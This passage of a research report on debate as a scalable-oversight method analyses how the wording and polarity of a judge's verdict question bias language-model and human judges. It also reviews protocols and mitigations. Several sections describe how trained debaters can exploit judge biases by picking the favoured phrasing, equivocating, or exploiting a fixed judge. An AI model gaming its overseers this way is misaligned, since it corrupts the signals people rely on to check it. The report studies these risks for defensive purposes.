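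The closest study is older and involves debates between people. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), by a different group from the detective study, used 1,500 written debates from debate.org. In each debate, one participant argued for a motion (Pro) and the other against it (Con), and the site's users had voted on who was more convincing. The researchers gave the full text to late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked which participant won. They also asked which participant lost the same debates. With only two participants, naming one as the winner or loser also identifies the other, so the two questions form a flip pair.

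GPT-4 agreed with the users' verdict 84% of the time when asked for the winner and 81% when asked for the loser. GPT-3.5's agreement fell from 82% to 38%.

GPT-3.5's score of 38% fits a judge that gave nearly the same answer every time. It would have scored about 18% if it had ignored the change and named the winner again, and 50% if it had guessed at random. Given that Con had won about 60% of the debates, the reported accuracy and F1 score imply that GPT-3.5 named Con as the loser in more than nine debates out of ten.

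Con was participant "B" and came second in the list of options, and Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards both the letter B and the second option. When the researchers asked for the winner, these biases favoured Con only slightly, and GPT-3.5 picked Con in 64% of debates. When they asked for the loser, the same biases worked against Con and apparently outweighed the arguments, plausibly because the model handled the less familiar question less reliably. In the threshold model, d fell close to zero, where a given shift does the most harm.

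GPT-4's accuracy dropped less, by under four points, but a small drop can still accompany a sizeable advantage for one side. The researchers don't report how often each side won when they asked GPT-4 for the loser, so the size of any such advantage is unknown.

The labels alone could also change who won. When Pro was called "1" and Con "−1", GPT-3.5 declared Pro the winner in 23% of the debates. Swapping the labels raised this to 63%. After the researchers balanced labels and positions, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards Pro and GPT-4 towards Con. GPT-3.5's lean could be a form of verdict attachment, since Pro is the side that affirms the motion.

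Both models are long out of date, and the users' votes measure persuasiveness, not truth. The result doesn't show how a current judge would react to "Is it unsafe?" It does show that the form of the question can determine a language model's verdict even when the model has read two opposing cases in full.

### Whether two-sided argument removes the effect

A defender of debate can reply that most of the evidence on wording comes from people and models who heard no arguments. In a debate, each side has a reason to stop the question from misleading the judge. If "Is it safe?" makes the judge too demanding, the debater arguing for safety can say that "safe" only means free of exploitable flaws.

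In the threshold model, arguments could help by making the right answer clearer, which raises d, or by correcting the judge's lean, which reduces δ. Raising d doesn't require anyone to mention the wording. If a good debate raises d from 1 to 3, a shift of 0.4 gives an advantage of four points instead of 16. But this depends on the arguments favouring the truth. Two equally skilled debaters may leave a weak judge less certain than before, and the wording would then matter more.

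The best support for the reply comes from the four judge instructions that Elasky and colleagues removed. Removing them affected the smaller judge in consultancy but hardly in debate. In debate, where a critic also speaks, macro-F1 stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 for both sizes of judge, with and without those instructions. The second speaker seems to have made the judge much less dependent on its prompt. The larger judge was hardly affected in consultancy either, though, so using a stronger judge may also reduce this dependence. Macro-F1, like accuracy, is also a poor guide to side advantage, because the judge could have been more willing to accept answers under one prompt than under the other while its score barely changed.

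In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who read both arguments leaned a third less towards the model's answer. This is a substantial reduction, but most of the lean remained.

Political campaigns offer a rough parallel, since voters hear both sides before they answer a yes-or-no question on the ballot. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* uses a natural experiment in which Fresno County kept the original wording of ballot measures while the rest of the state voted on a revised version. The wording affected the result when a measure had attracted little attention, but its effect was not statistically significant for measures with vigorous campaigns, such as Proposition 23. However, Hastings and Cann (2014), in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, found strong effects of the ballot title in an experiment on a hotly contested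 issue that voters understood fairly well. Ballot wording also differs from polarity, because a title can tell voters something about the measure or make it sound more attractive. Unlike a debate judge, who starts undecided, many voters in a heated campaign have made up their minds before they see the ballot.

Debaters can remove some of the causes by explaining the question, such as what "safe" means or what standard of proof applies. It is harder to see how they could argue a judge out of a preference for the letter B, or for whichever option comes last, if the judge is unaware of it. GPT-3.5's preference for "−1" persisted through debates of three to five rounds, though the debaters didn't know which labels they would be given. Liu, Liu and He also found in preliminary tests that adding a definition of winning to the prompt made no significant difference to the models' performance.

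Debaters also have no duty to explain the question fairly. The objector gains if the judge believes that "safe" means proven safe, and the defender gains if the judge believes that "unsafe" requires a working exploit. Each may argue for the standard that helps its case, and the judge then has to decide what the question means as well as whether the patch is safe.

Finally, the debaters have to know what the judge is being asked. In the prompts that Carro and colleagues used, the debaters learn the topic and the two stances, but not the instructions that tell the judge how to phrase the verdict. They also have about 200 words per turn, so even a debater who knew the exact wording and suspected that it was unhelpful would have less room for evidence if it said so.

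## What the bias does in training and in nested debates

A debater can benefit from the wording of the verdict question without seeing it. Training reinforces whatever wins, so a model can learn which claims the judge tends to accept. The amount of harm depends on whether the debater can choose its side, the phrasing of the claim, or only its arguments.

### Random sides and a fixed question

Suppose developers ask "Is it safe?" in every debate and assign the sides at random. With the earlier figures for the threshold model (log-odds of 1 for the correct side and a shift of 0.4 towards "yes"), a debater who is right wins 80% of the time as the defender and 65% as the objector. Since the debater can't choose its side, it can win more often only by arguing better. Averaged over the two sides, a small improvement in its arguments raises its win rate by only 1.5% less than it would with a neutral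 judge.

The bias adds noise to the reward, because a weak argument for "safe" may get a higher reward than a better argument for "unsafe". Many training algorithms remove this noise by comparing several attempts from the same side of the same debate. Without such comparisons, averaging more votes reduces other noise but not this noise, because every vote has the same bias. The side a correct debater is assigned accounts for about 3% of the variance in its reward with one verdict per debate, and about 20% with the average of eight votes, if the votes are otherwise independent.

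### One role with the favoured answer

In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the judge always ruled on Alice's answer and Bob always attacked it. A judge that leans towards "correct" raises Alice's reward on every problem and lowers Bob's. The threshold model shows how much of her reward would still depend on being right:

| Shift towards "correct" | Alice wins with a right answer | Alice wins with a wrong answer | Extra votes for being right, out of eight |
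|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 35% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 0.8 |

A shift of the same size towards "incorrect" lowers the win rates but leaves the last column unchanged. A moderate lean therefore reduces the reward for being right only a little here, but a severe one removes most of it. Severe leans do occur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything in Huang's dilemmas, which implies a shift of about 3 towards "no" if it found the dilemmas close.

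The direction of the bias matters more if developers reinforce every accepted answer. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer then teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

The favoured role also gains from confusion. If the judge can't follow the debate at all, a shift of 0.4 gives Alice 60% of the verdicts. She would then prefer a clear debate to a confusing one only if she were at least 55% confident in her answer, compared with 50% with a neutral judge.

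Kenton and colleagues nevertheless found that debate training worked better than training a single model against the same judge. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with a single model, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. As training continued, accuracy stayed close to its peak with debate but declined with the single model. Models trained against a fixed judge do learn to exploit its weaknesses, and in early runs the critic won almost every debate until the researchers limited the length of its responses.

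The experiment can't show how much a different verdict question would have mattered, because the question stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient between the verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Like accuracy, this coefficient would barely change with a moderate lean. If half of Alice's answers are right, a shift of 0.4 lowers it only from 0.46 to 0.45. They also looked for a decline during training, but a lean present from the start would not produce one.

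### Choosing a side or a phrasing

The incentives change if the model can choose what to argue. Suppose it reads a patch, decides whether to argue "safe" or "unsafe", and faces an opponent who takes the other side. The judge always answers the question "Is it safe?"

With a neutral judge, the model should argue for whichever answer it thinks more likely. With a shift of 0.4 towards "yes", it should argue "safe" whenever it thinks the probability of safety is above 33%. The threshold drops to 11% in closer debates, where the correct side's log-odds are only 0.5. If the log-odds are 0.4 or less, the model does best by arguing "safe" whatever it believes, so training would teach it to call patches safe.

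The same thing happens if the debater can choose the phrasing. Being right rather than wrong raises its log-odds of winning by 2d, and having the favoured phrasing rather than the unfavoured one raises them by 2δ. Phrasing therefore matters more than being right when the wording shift δ is larger than the pull of the evidence d.

Phrasing may also be easier to learn than how to solve the problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. A lean towards "yes" is an error that can recur across questions in this way.

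The critic, Bob, also learned to dispute the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. This sometimes won Bob a few votes but rarely a majority. Bob could not change the verdict question, though. A debater able to change it could exploit the judge's bias more directly.

### When the judge sees only part of the argument

Debaters get that opportunity in nested debate, where they break a claim into subclaims, break those down further, and leave the judge to rule on only a few of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the author traces the calculation. The reviewer disputes a call to a software library, and the author cites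 the documentation. The reviewer replies that the company uses a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the company uses without understanding the rest of the code.

If the dispute narrows to one subclaim in this way, any bias in the ruling on that subclaim biases the final verdict by the same amount. Suppose the login patch is safe only if the company uses version 3 of a library, and a change of wording raises the chance that the judge accepts that subclaim from 60% to 70%. The defender's chance of winning the whole debate also rises from 60% to 70%, however many other subclaims the debaters have discussed.

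Bias builds up differently if the judge has to accept several subclaims. Suppose the patch changes eight parts of the login system, each of them safe, and the defender wins only if the judge accepts all eight. If the judge's errors are independent, the defender's chance of winning is the acceptance rate for one subclaim raised to the eighth power:

| Acceptance rate for each true subclaim | All eight accepted |
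|---|---|
| 93% | 56% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 97% | 78% |

A four-point difference on each of the eight subclaims becomes a 22-point difference in the verdict. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on all eight, the overall rate will be closer to the rate for a single subclaim.

A lean towards "yes" can even make this debate fairer. Suppose the judge accepts true subclaims 95% of the time and false ones 5% of the time. The objector then wins about 97% of debates about patches with one unsafe part out of eight, while the defender wins only 66% of debates about safe patches. This gives the objector an advantage of about 30 points, because one rejection is enough to win. If a lean towards "yes" raises the two acceptance rates to 97% and 7%, the advantage falls to about 16 points. An equal lean towards "no" raises it to about 42.

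The debaters write the subclaims, so they also set the polarity. The defender could offer the subclaim "Every login path checks the user's password" and ask the judge to accept it, or offer "Some login path skips the password check" and ask the judge to reject it. The defender's position is the same either way. A defender would learn in training to use whichever wording the judge favours, even if the developers had balanced the question about the whole patch.

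### Letting the challenger overwrite some answers

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a partial defence against judges' errors. In this version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Irving assumes that the judge gets at most a fraction ε of questions wrong, but that nobody knows which ones.

Bob then chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If the judge would wrongly accept one of Alice's subclaims, Bob can mark that question and correct the answer. He can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Irving says that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice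 can win if and only if she has such an argument, but is less sure about debaters with limited computing power.

A rule that covered every possible question would be too long to write down. Irving therefore suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to mark each question as it comes up. The developers reset Cliff after every answer to keep the rule consistent, and test him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would have to work out much of Bob's strategy in advance, which could be very difficult.

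This defence is best suited to rare mistakes, but a wording shift affects almost every close question. If each question has a score, in log-odds, for how strongly the evidence supports "yes", a shift of 0.4 towards "yes" reverses the judge's usual answer wherever the score is between −0.4 and 0. That is 5% of questions if scores are spread evenly from −4 to 4, and 20% if the debaters ask the judge only close questions, with scores from −1 to 1. In the second case, Alice would need an argument that could survive errors on a fifth of the questions.

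Irving's proposal has a related caveat, which is that ε is undefined until someone specifies the set of questions it is a fraction of. People may correctly answer nearly all the questions they normally encounter but make mistakes on the strange questions that trained debaters steer them towards. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that the judge answers most of them correctly.

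In the discussion below the proposal, a reader raised the opposite worry. The questions that matter to any one case may be so small a share of all questions that Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice would lose even when she was right. It is also hard to choose ε when nobody has the true answers. One reply suggested raising it until debates stop producing useful results and then lowering it a little, but that method doesn't check whether the resulting ε is safe.

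Bob is also the only one who can overwrite answers. This protects against a judge who leans towards accepting Alice's claims, but if the judge leans towards rejecting them, an honest Alice has to overcome both that lean and Bob's power to overwrite. In a comment on the research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team, Irving described a more cautious version, in which the protocol checks whether errors on some fraction ε of the questions could change the outcome and returns "uncertain" if they could. That would be a reasonable result for a patch whose verdict depends on the wording of a close subclaim.

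Irving leaves it to other methods to handle errors that developers can locate. Wording bias may partly be this kind of error, since asking a question both ways can reveal it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their protocol to solve a different problem, called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes, but Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that a factor exists, but neither can find it, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge.

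In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks the subclaim whose probability she thinks is most wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates conflict with his old one in the direction she predicted.
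5. In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

If Alice has hidden a flaw that she can't find herself, she can't tell which of Bob's probabilities is wrong, so she can't reliably benefit from it.

An honest Alice needs a further condition, called *stability*, to be sure of winning. Suppose that each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of getting the wrong answer, and that the errors may coincide in any way. The claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

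probability of a wrong answer to the claim ≤ ρε.

The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's separate error probability, as this report does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, someone would have to reverse a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. If they chose that quarter at random, each supporting study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all n of its subclaims to be true, one error overturns it and ρ is n, so the claim that all eight parts of the patch are safe has a ρ of 8. The claim that the patch is unsafe because one part has a working exploit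 has a ρ of 1, however the developers word the question.

### What a shared shift does to stability

Stability already allows for errors that coincide, so a bias that affects every subclaim doesn't contradict the definition. But it can use up the margin that stability provides. Suppose a judge rules on 99 studies, 66 of which support the drug, and gets each right 80% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel, and the judge finds the correct majority more than 99% of the time. A wording shift of 0.4 towards "no" lowers the acceptance rate for the supporting studies only from 80% to 73%, but it lowers the judge's chance of finding the correct majority to 79%.

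The shift also raises the error rate on supporting studies from 20% to 27%. With a ρ of 4, stability gives no guarantee at error rates of 25% or higher, because 4 × 25% is 100%.

In the last round of the debate, the bias can also reward Alice for challenging a correct estimate. If she says that Bob's probability for a subclaim is too low, her reward is 1 if the judge accepts the subclaim and 0 otherwise, minus Bob's probability. Suppose Bob correctly thinks that a subclaim has a 60% chance of being true, but the wording leads the judge to accept such subclaims 70% of the time. Alice then gains 0.10 on average by calling Bob's estimate too low, even if she knows nothing about the subclaim.

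That is a large reward in this protocol, where the theory guarantees an honest Alice only 1/4³, or about 0.016, with a ρ of 4 and two levels of subclaims. Bob can keep Alice from gaining it if he learns to predict the judge's answers instead of the truth, but then his estimates contain the wording bias too. The proofs assume the judge's answer is correct, so they don't count this as an error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to ensure that an honest Alice can win. Without it, Bob can still defeat false arguments, so the usual failure is that some true claims lose. But Bob's ability to defeat false arguments depends on correct answers in the last round, where a bias towards "yes" could let a false subclaim through.

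In any case, training may not reach the outcome the theory predicts. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used the protocol to train a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with stronger models as the judge. The debates did not reliably elicit truthful reasoning, and the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, the model that contradicted itself most often in the rewording tests by Hwang and colleagues, so larger models might do better.

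### Sampling one subclaim at a time

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* builds on this work and replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler task. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the ρ of her argument is above an agreed limit, Bob can object that it is too sensitive, and she loses at once. For example, if 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can reject the argument without reading any of them. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each could affect the result. They repeat these steps on the chosen subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the judge.

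The guarantees are stronger than in prover-estimator debate. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not just on average. If Alice's answer is wrong, the probability of catching her in each run is at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and two levels, this minimum is 1 in 16, so the chance of catching her at least once in 48 runs is about 95%.

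These guarantees assume that the judge always rules correctly on the final subclaim, so that a single loss proves Alice wrong. Suppose the judge accepts true subclaims only 95% of the time, with independent errors. An honest Alice would have a 91% chance of losing at least one of the 48 runs. That chance would rise to 97% if the wording lowered the acceptance rate to 93%, and fall to 77% if the wording raised the acceptance rate to 97%.

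The developers could allow Alice a few losses. At an acceptance rate of 95%, an honest Alice would lose 2.4 of the 48 runs on average. A dishonest Alice whom Bob's sampling catches only 1 time in 16 would lose about 5, if the judge also rejects false subclaims 95% of the time. But at 93%, an honest Alice would lose 3.4, so the developers would need to know how the wording affects the judge to choose a sensible limit on losses.

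We don't yet know how much small changes affect real judges in these protocols. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The alignment team's agenda calls for research on whether stability is a problem in practice, by testing small perturbations on both people and AI systems. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda calls for the same research on human subjects, and lists it among the questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work. Reversing the polarity of a subclaim would be one such perturbation.

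## Protocol designs that reduce the effect

The losing side in a referendum or a debate may blame the wording of the question. The Electoral Commission, the UK's independent elections watchdog, has twice recommended changes to a major referendum question because people thought the wording favoured one side. It recommended removing "Do you agree" from the 2014 Scottish independence question, and adding "or leave the European Union" to the 2016 question, which had only mentioned remaining. Removing leading phrases and naming both options are also the simplest fixes for a debate protocol.

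### Two referendum questions

For the 2014 vote on Scottish independence, the Scottish Government proposed asking "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Researchers tested this question on 265 people for the Electoral Commission. According to Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, participants found it clear and could answer as they intended, but people on both sides thought "Do you agree" might lead voters towards yes. They expected this to matter only for voters who were very undecided or easily led. One voter, quoted in Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's biased referendum question* (2013), felt that answering no "goes against the grain". The Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the ballot used that question with the answers yes and no.

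In 2015, ministers proposed to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with yes and no as the answers. The Electoral Commission (2015) did not consider this significantly leading, but reported that people thought it biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "yes" was the answer for keeping things as they were. If Remain won, people who wanted to leave might doubt that the result was legitimate. The Commission therefore recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the end of the question and replacing yes and no with the two options written out in full.

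Polls give a better idea of how much the wording changed people's answers than the Commission's interviews, which recorded what people thought of it. UK Parliament's *Current separation referendum question "biased" says Scottish Affairs Committee* describes a poll of 3,900 Scottish adults in which 41% chose independence when asked "Do you agree", 39% when the question added "or disagree", and 33% when it offered independence or remaining part of the United Kingdom. If the last version was neutral, "Do you agree" shifted answers toward independence by 0.34 in log-odds.

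The shift was smaller for the European question. Number Cruncher's *UK EU referendum* reports a June 2015 poll in which, among people who gave a voting intention, staying in led by 30 points with a yes-or-no question and by 21 with a choice between staying and leaving. That is a shift of 0.19, close to the 0.2 implied by the surveys Krosnick reviewed, though the samples were small.

Named answers may not be neutral either. In 2021, Ford, Johns and Garry asked each of 2,837 Scots one of three questions about independence, chosen at random. Support for independence was highest with "Do you agree", lower with the 2014 referendum question, and lowest when the choice was to "remain" in or "leave" the United Kingdom. The gap between the highest and lowest was only just statistically significant. Brexit may have contributed to it, because many supporters of independence have thought of themselves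 as Remainers since that vote and may dislike an option called "Leave".

Chatham House's *The EU Referendum vote will go to whoever offers a safer future* argues that wording matters less in a referendum than in a poll, because after a long campaign people know which side they are on. Ford and colleagues point out that they found a wording effect even after a decade of argument about independence. Debate judges are more like undecided voters than voters who have already picked a side.

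### Naming both answers

The judge of the login patch could choose between "The patch has no exploitable flaw" and "The patch has at least one exploitable flaw". Neither answer is a "yes", and the judge sees both claims. This requires no extra work, but the designer still has to order and label the statements, and some judges may be reluctant to accuse a colleague of writing a flawed patch.

The question placed above the two statements can also bias the verdict. In all 48 combinations of model and language that Huang and colleagues tested with plain questions, the model was biased towards the statement that repeated the question's key word. Asking "Which statement is correct?" instead of "Is the patch safe?" avoids this problem.

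Carro and colleagues used two named statements in all their experiments. They wrote 100 pairs about ten scientific developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, each with a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

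| Judge and protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Three people voting, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

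The gains for people in debates and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

These results show that people can use the format well, but not that it reduces bias, because no group answered a yes-or-no question about the same debates. Another limitation is that in all ten topics, the true side held that scientists had achieved something or were making progress on it, and the false side denied this. A debate that only made judges more willing to believe in new technology would therefore have raised their accuracy. Including topics where the sceptical side is right would separate this effect from better judgement.

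### Asking both ways

Developers can put "Is it safe?" to one judge and "Is it unsafe?" to another, then average the results. If the judge is a language model, two separate calls are enough. In the threshold model, with log-odds of 1 for the correct side and a shift of 0.4 towards "yes", the correct side wins 80% of the time when the correct answer is "yes" and 65% when it is "no". If each verdict counts for half, a correct debater earns 72% of the reward on average, so neither side has an advantage. Average accuracy is also 72%, less than one percentage point below a neutral judge's.

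Averaging across the two wordings cancels any pull towards "yes", including verdict attachment, without identifying its cause, but only if the pull is equally strong under both. If "Is it safe?" shifts the judge by 0.4 towards "yes" and "Is it unsafe?" by only 0.1, the defender keeps an advantage of about six points.

Negated questions are especially likely to break this condition. When Huang and colleagues put questions in the negative and scored the opening yes or no by a fixed rule, the lean towards yes or no reversed in 19 of the 48 combinations. It is therefore better to pair "Is it safe?" with "Is it unsafe?" than with "Isn't it safe?"

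Developers can accept a verdict only when both answers favor the same side, instead of averaging the two. If the judge's errors are independent, this settles 59% of debates in the example and gets 88% of those right, for safe and unsafe patches alike. The bias cancels because the correct side always needs one yes and one no. A neutral judge asked twice would give conflicting answers in 39% of debates, compared with 41% for this judge, so a single conflict mostly indicates a close case and is weak evidence of wording bias.

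The developers must then decide what to do with the other 41%. If the company releases only patches with two "safe" verdicts, only 7% of unsafe patches get through, but the defender wins just 52% of debates about safe ones. That could be a sensible policy for login software. In training, however, counting every conflict as a win for the objector would give one side a much larger advantage than the wording did. Splitting the reward avoids this, as does sending the case to a better judge, though that costs more.

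Filtering by confidence also involves a trade-off, because it raises accuracy by discarding verdicts. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. A threshold of 85 raised it to just 75% and left only 28% of the verdicts. A confident judge can still be biased by wording, so this filter does not replace asking the question with both wordings.

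It takes less work to measure the judge's bias toward "yes" or "no" once and correct for it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that calibration can often remove this bias. For the patch judge, this would mean subtracting 0.4 from the log-odds of every "yes". The correction may not carry over to new conditions. In the study by Huang and colleagues, more than half of the variation in yes-no bias was specific to the pairing of model and language, so it could not be predicted from the average for each.

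### When the wordings are not opposites

Averaging the verdicts from two questions works only if a correct yes to one means a correct no to the other. Suppose no judge has a wording bias, and 70% think a patch has no flaw, 15% think it has a minor one, and 15% think it is dangerous. Then 70% side with the defender by answering yes to "Is it safe?", and 85% do so by answering no to "Is it dangerous?" The average is 77.5%, which is not the share of judges who hold any particular view.

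Hill and Roberts's correction shows what goes wrong. Let T₁ and T₂ be the shares who would side with the defender under each question if wording had no effect, and let δ now be the bias in percentage points. The two results are T₁ + δ and T₂ − δ, so

average = (T₁ + T₂) / 2 and half the difference = δ + (T₁ − T₂) / 2.

If T₁ and T₂ are equal, the average is the true share and half the difference is the bias. Otherwise, the average combines two different opinions, and half the difference includes both bias and the difference in meaning between the wordings. In the example, half the difference is −7.5 points, which looks like a lean towards "no". Asking more judges would reduce random error in both figures but would not separate bias from meaning.

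Averaging verdicts from two opposite wordings works especially badly when the questions are "Is the patch proven safe?" and "Is the patch proven unsafe?" A careful judge answers no to both unless the case is nearly certain, so each debater wins once and the average is a tie for nearly every patch worth debating. Developers have to fix the definitions in the questions before they balance the wording.

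### Juries

A jury reduces random errors, but jurors who read the same question share its bias. Suppose three jurors answer "Is it safe?" in the example with log-odds of 1. A majority vote raises accuracy from 72% to 81%, but it also raises the defender's advantage from 16 points to 19.

In closer debates, a larger jury can make the bias much worse. If the evidence favors the correct side by only 0.2 in log-odds, a 0.4 shift toward "yes" outweighs it when that side needs a "no" verdict. A correct objector then wins 45% of the time with one juror and 39% with seven, while a correct defender's advantage over a correct objector doubles from 20 percentage points to 40.

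Asking half of the jurors "Is it unsafe?" removes this advantage, provided the bias is equally strong in both directions. With three jurors, two have to get the same wording, which leaves an advantage of about six points for the side that wording favours. Developers can either use an even number of jurors and a rule for ties, or choose at random which wording the extra juror gets.

Carro and colleagues tested juries that all used one form of question, but some of the juries shared a different bias. They instructed each copy of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with either a true or a false belief about the general topic. When most copies on a jury shared a false belief, voting usually preserved the error, and using seven copies instead of three did not significantly improve accuracy.

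Discussion can undo the benefit of mixed wordings, because jurors tend to join the majority. In panels of three copies, 25% of jurors in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. A jury with mixed wordings should therefore vote before discussion. Discussion didn't help human jurors either, whose accuracy was 63% before it and 62% after.

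Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-member panels that mixed different models. The panel members also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement. Mixing models could also cancel some wording bias if the models lean towards different answers, but this isn't reliable because models sometimes all lean towards "no".

### Sides, speaking order and transcripts

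Assigning "safe" and "unsafe" at random stops either model from always having the favoured answer, but doesn't remove the noise in the rewards. Randomising the speaking order similarly spreads the second speaker's advantage evenly between the sides without removing it from individual debates.

When debaters take turns simultaneously, neither gets the last word, but the exchange is slower because debaters must wait a round to answer an objection. One speech must still appear above the other on the page.

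Carro and colleagues dealt with this by showing every debate in both orders, which turned 100 debates into 200. The swap doubles the judging but requires no new speeches. It works properly only with simultaneous turns, because a reply makes little sense when it appears before the speech it answers. For turn-by-turn debates, developers would have to run a second debate with the other side speaking first.

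Answer options need the same treatment, in the exact format that the judge will use. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5-mini strongly favoured the last option in yes-or-no answers. It also favoured the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice, but favoured the first by 15.8 points when it restated its verdict in an open answer. A developer who used the yes-or-no bias to correct open answers would therefore adjust them in the wrong direction.

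### Ratings and free text

A judge could rate from 0 to 100 how likely the patch is to be safe and, in a separate call, how likely it is to be unsafe. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives a verdict without the words "yes" and "no". The ratings are graded, so small changes of opinion affect the reward even when they don't flip the verdict. The developers still need to balance which end of the scale means "safe" and decide how to turn a rating into a verdict. Asking only how likely the patch is to be safe would give the judge just one claim to consider, and that setup remained biased in Hill and Roberts's surveys.

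The judge can give its verdict in free text, which a second model reads and classifies. This removes fixed answer words and letters, but it requires another model call, and some answers favour neither side. Free-text verdicts can still depend on how the prompt presents the choice. For example, GPT-5-mini preferred the first option in open restatements.

### Settling the wording before the argument

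None of these designs prevents a dispute about what "safe" means. The debaters could settle that before they argue, by proposing definitions or objecting to the verdict question. One might ask whether a flaw counts if only an administrator can exploit it, and the developers could write the answer into the verdict question. The debaters should be able to change definitions but not polarity, because otherwise they would learn to ask for whichever wording the judge favours.

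Ambiguity can also enter during the debate. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this in 2019, when they ran debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater would use a phrase in one sense to defend a claim and in another to draw a conclusion from it. In a simple example, the debater says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each count is defensible on its own, but together they count 5 twice.

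In the patch debate, the objector might say that the patch "exposes" login tokens. If "exposes" means that the patch writes the tokens to a protected internal log, the claim is true but harmless. If it means that attackers can read the tokens, the claim is false, though it would make the patch unsafe if it were true. The objector can switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the defender challenges.

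The OpenAI researchers' solution was *cross-examination*. The defender questions an earlier copy of the objector, which can't adapt its answer to the later exchange because it hasn't seen it. The defender might ask whether "exposes" means that an attacker can read the tokens. If the copy commits to one meaning, the defender attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If different copies give different answers, the defender shows the judge the contradiction.

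In the mathematical version of debate, letting debaters question copies of each other extends the problems that a debate can settle from the class PSPACE to NEXP, which contains it. The practical evidence is several promising examples. The researchers also suspected that the game has no stable solution, because each debater wants to be unpredictable to the opponent's copies but consistent with its own, which could make training erratic.

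In one proposed variant of debate, two copies of a debater answer the same yes-or-no question, and the debater loses if they disagree. The copies could avoid losing by always saying yes. A reader suggested asking one copy whether a claim is true and the other whether it is false, so that two yeses would be a contradiction.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a protocol in which two models that gave different answers to an expert-level question try to resolve their disagreement. They look for the *crux*, the premise or step behind the disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer in any of up to five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question. The judge's accuracy averaged 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for debate and 57.0% when it read independent arguments from the two models.

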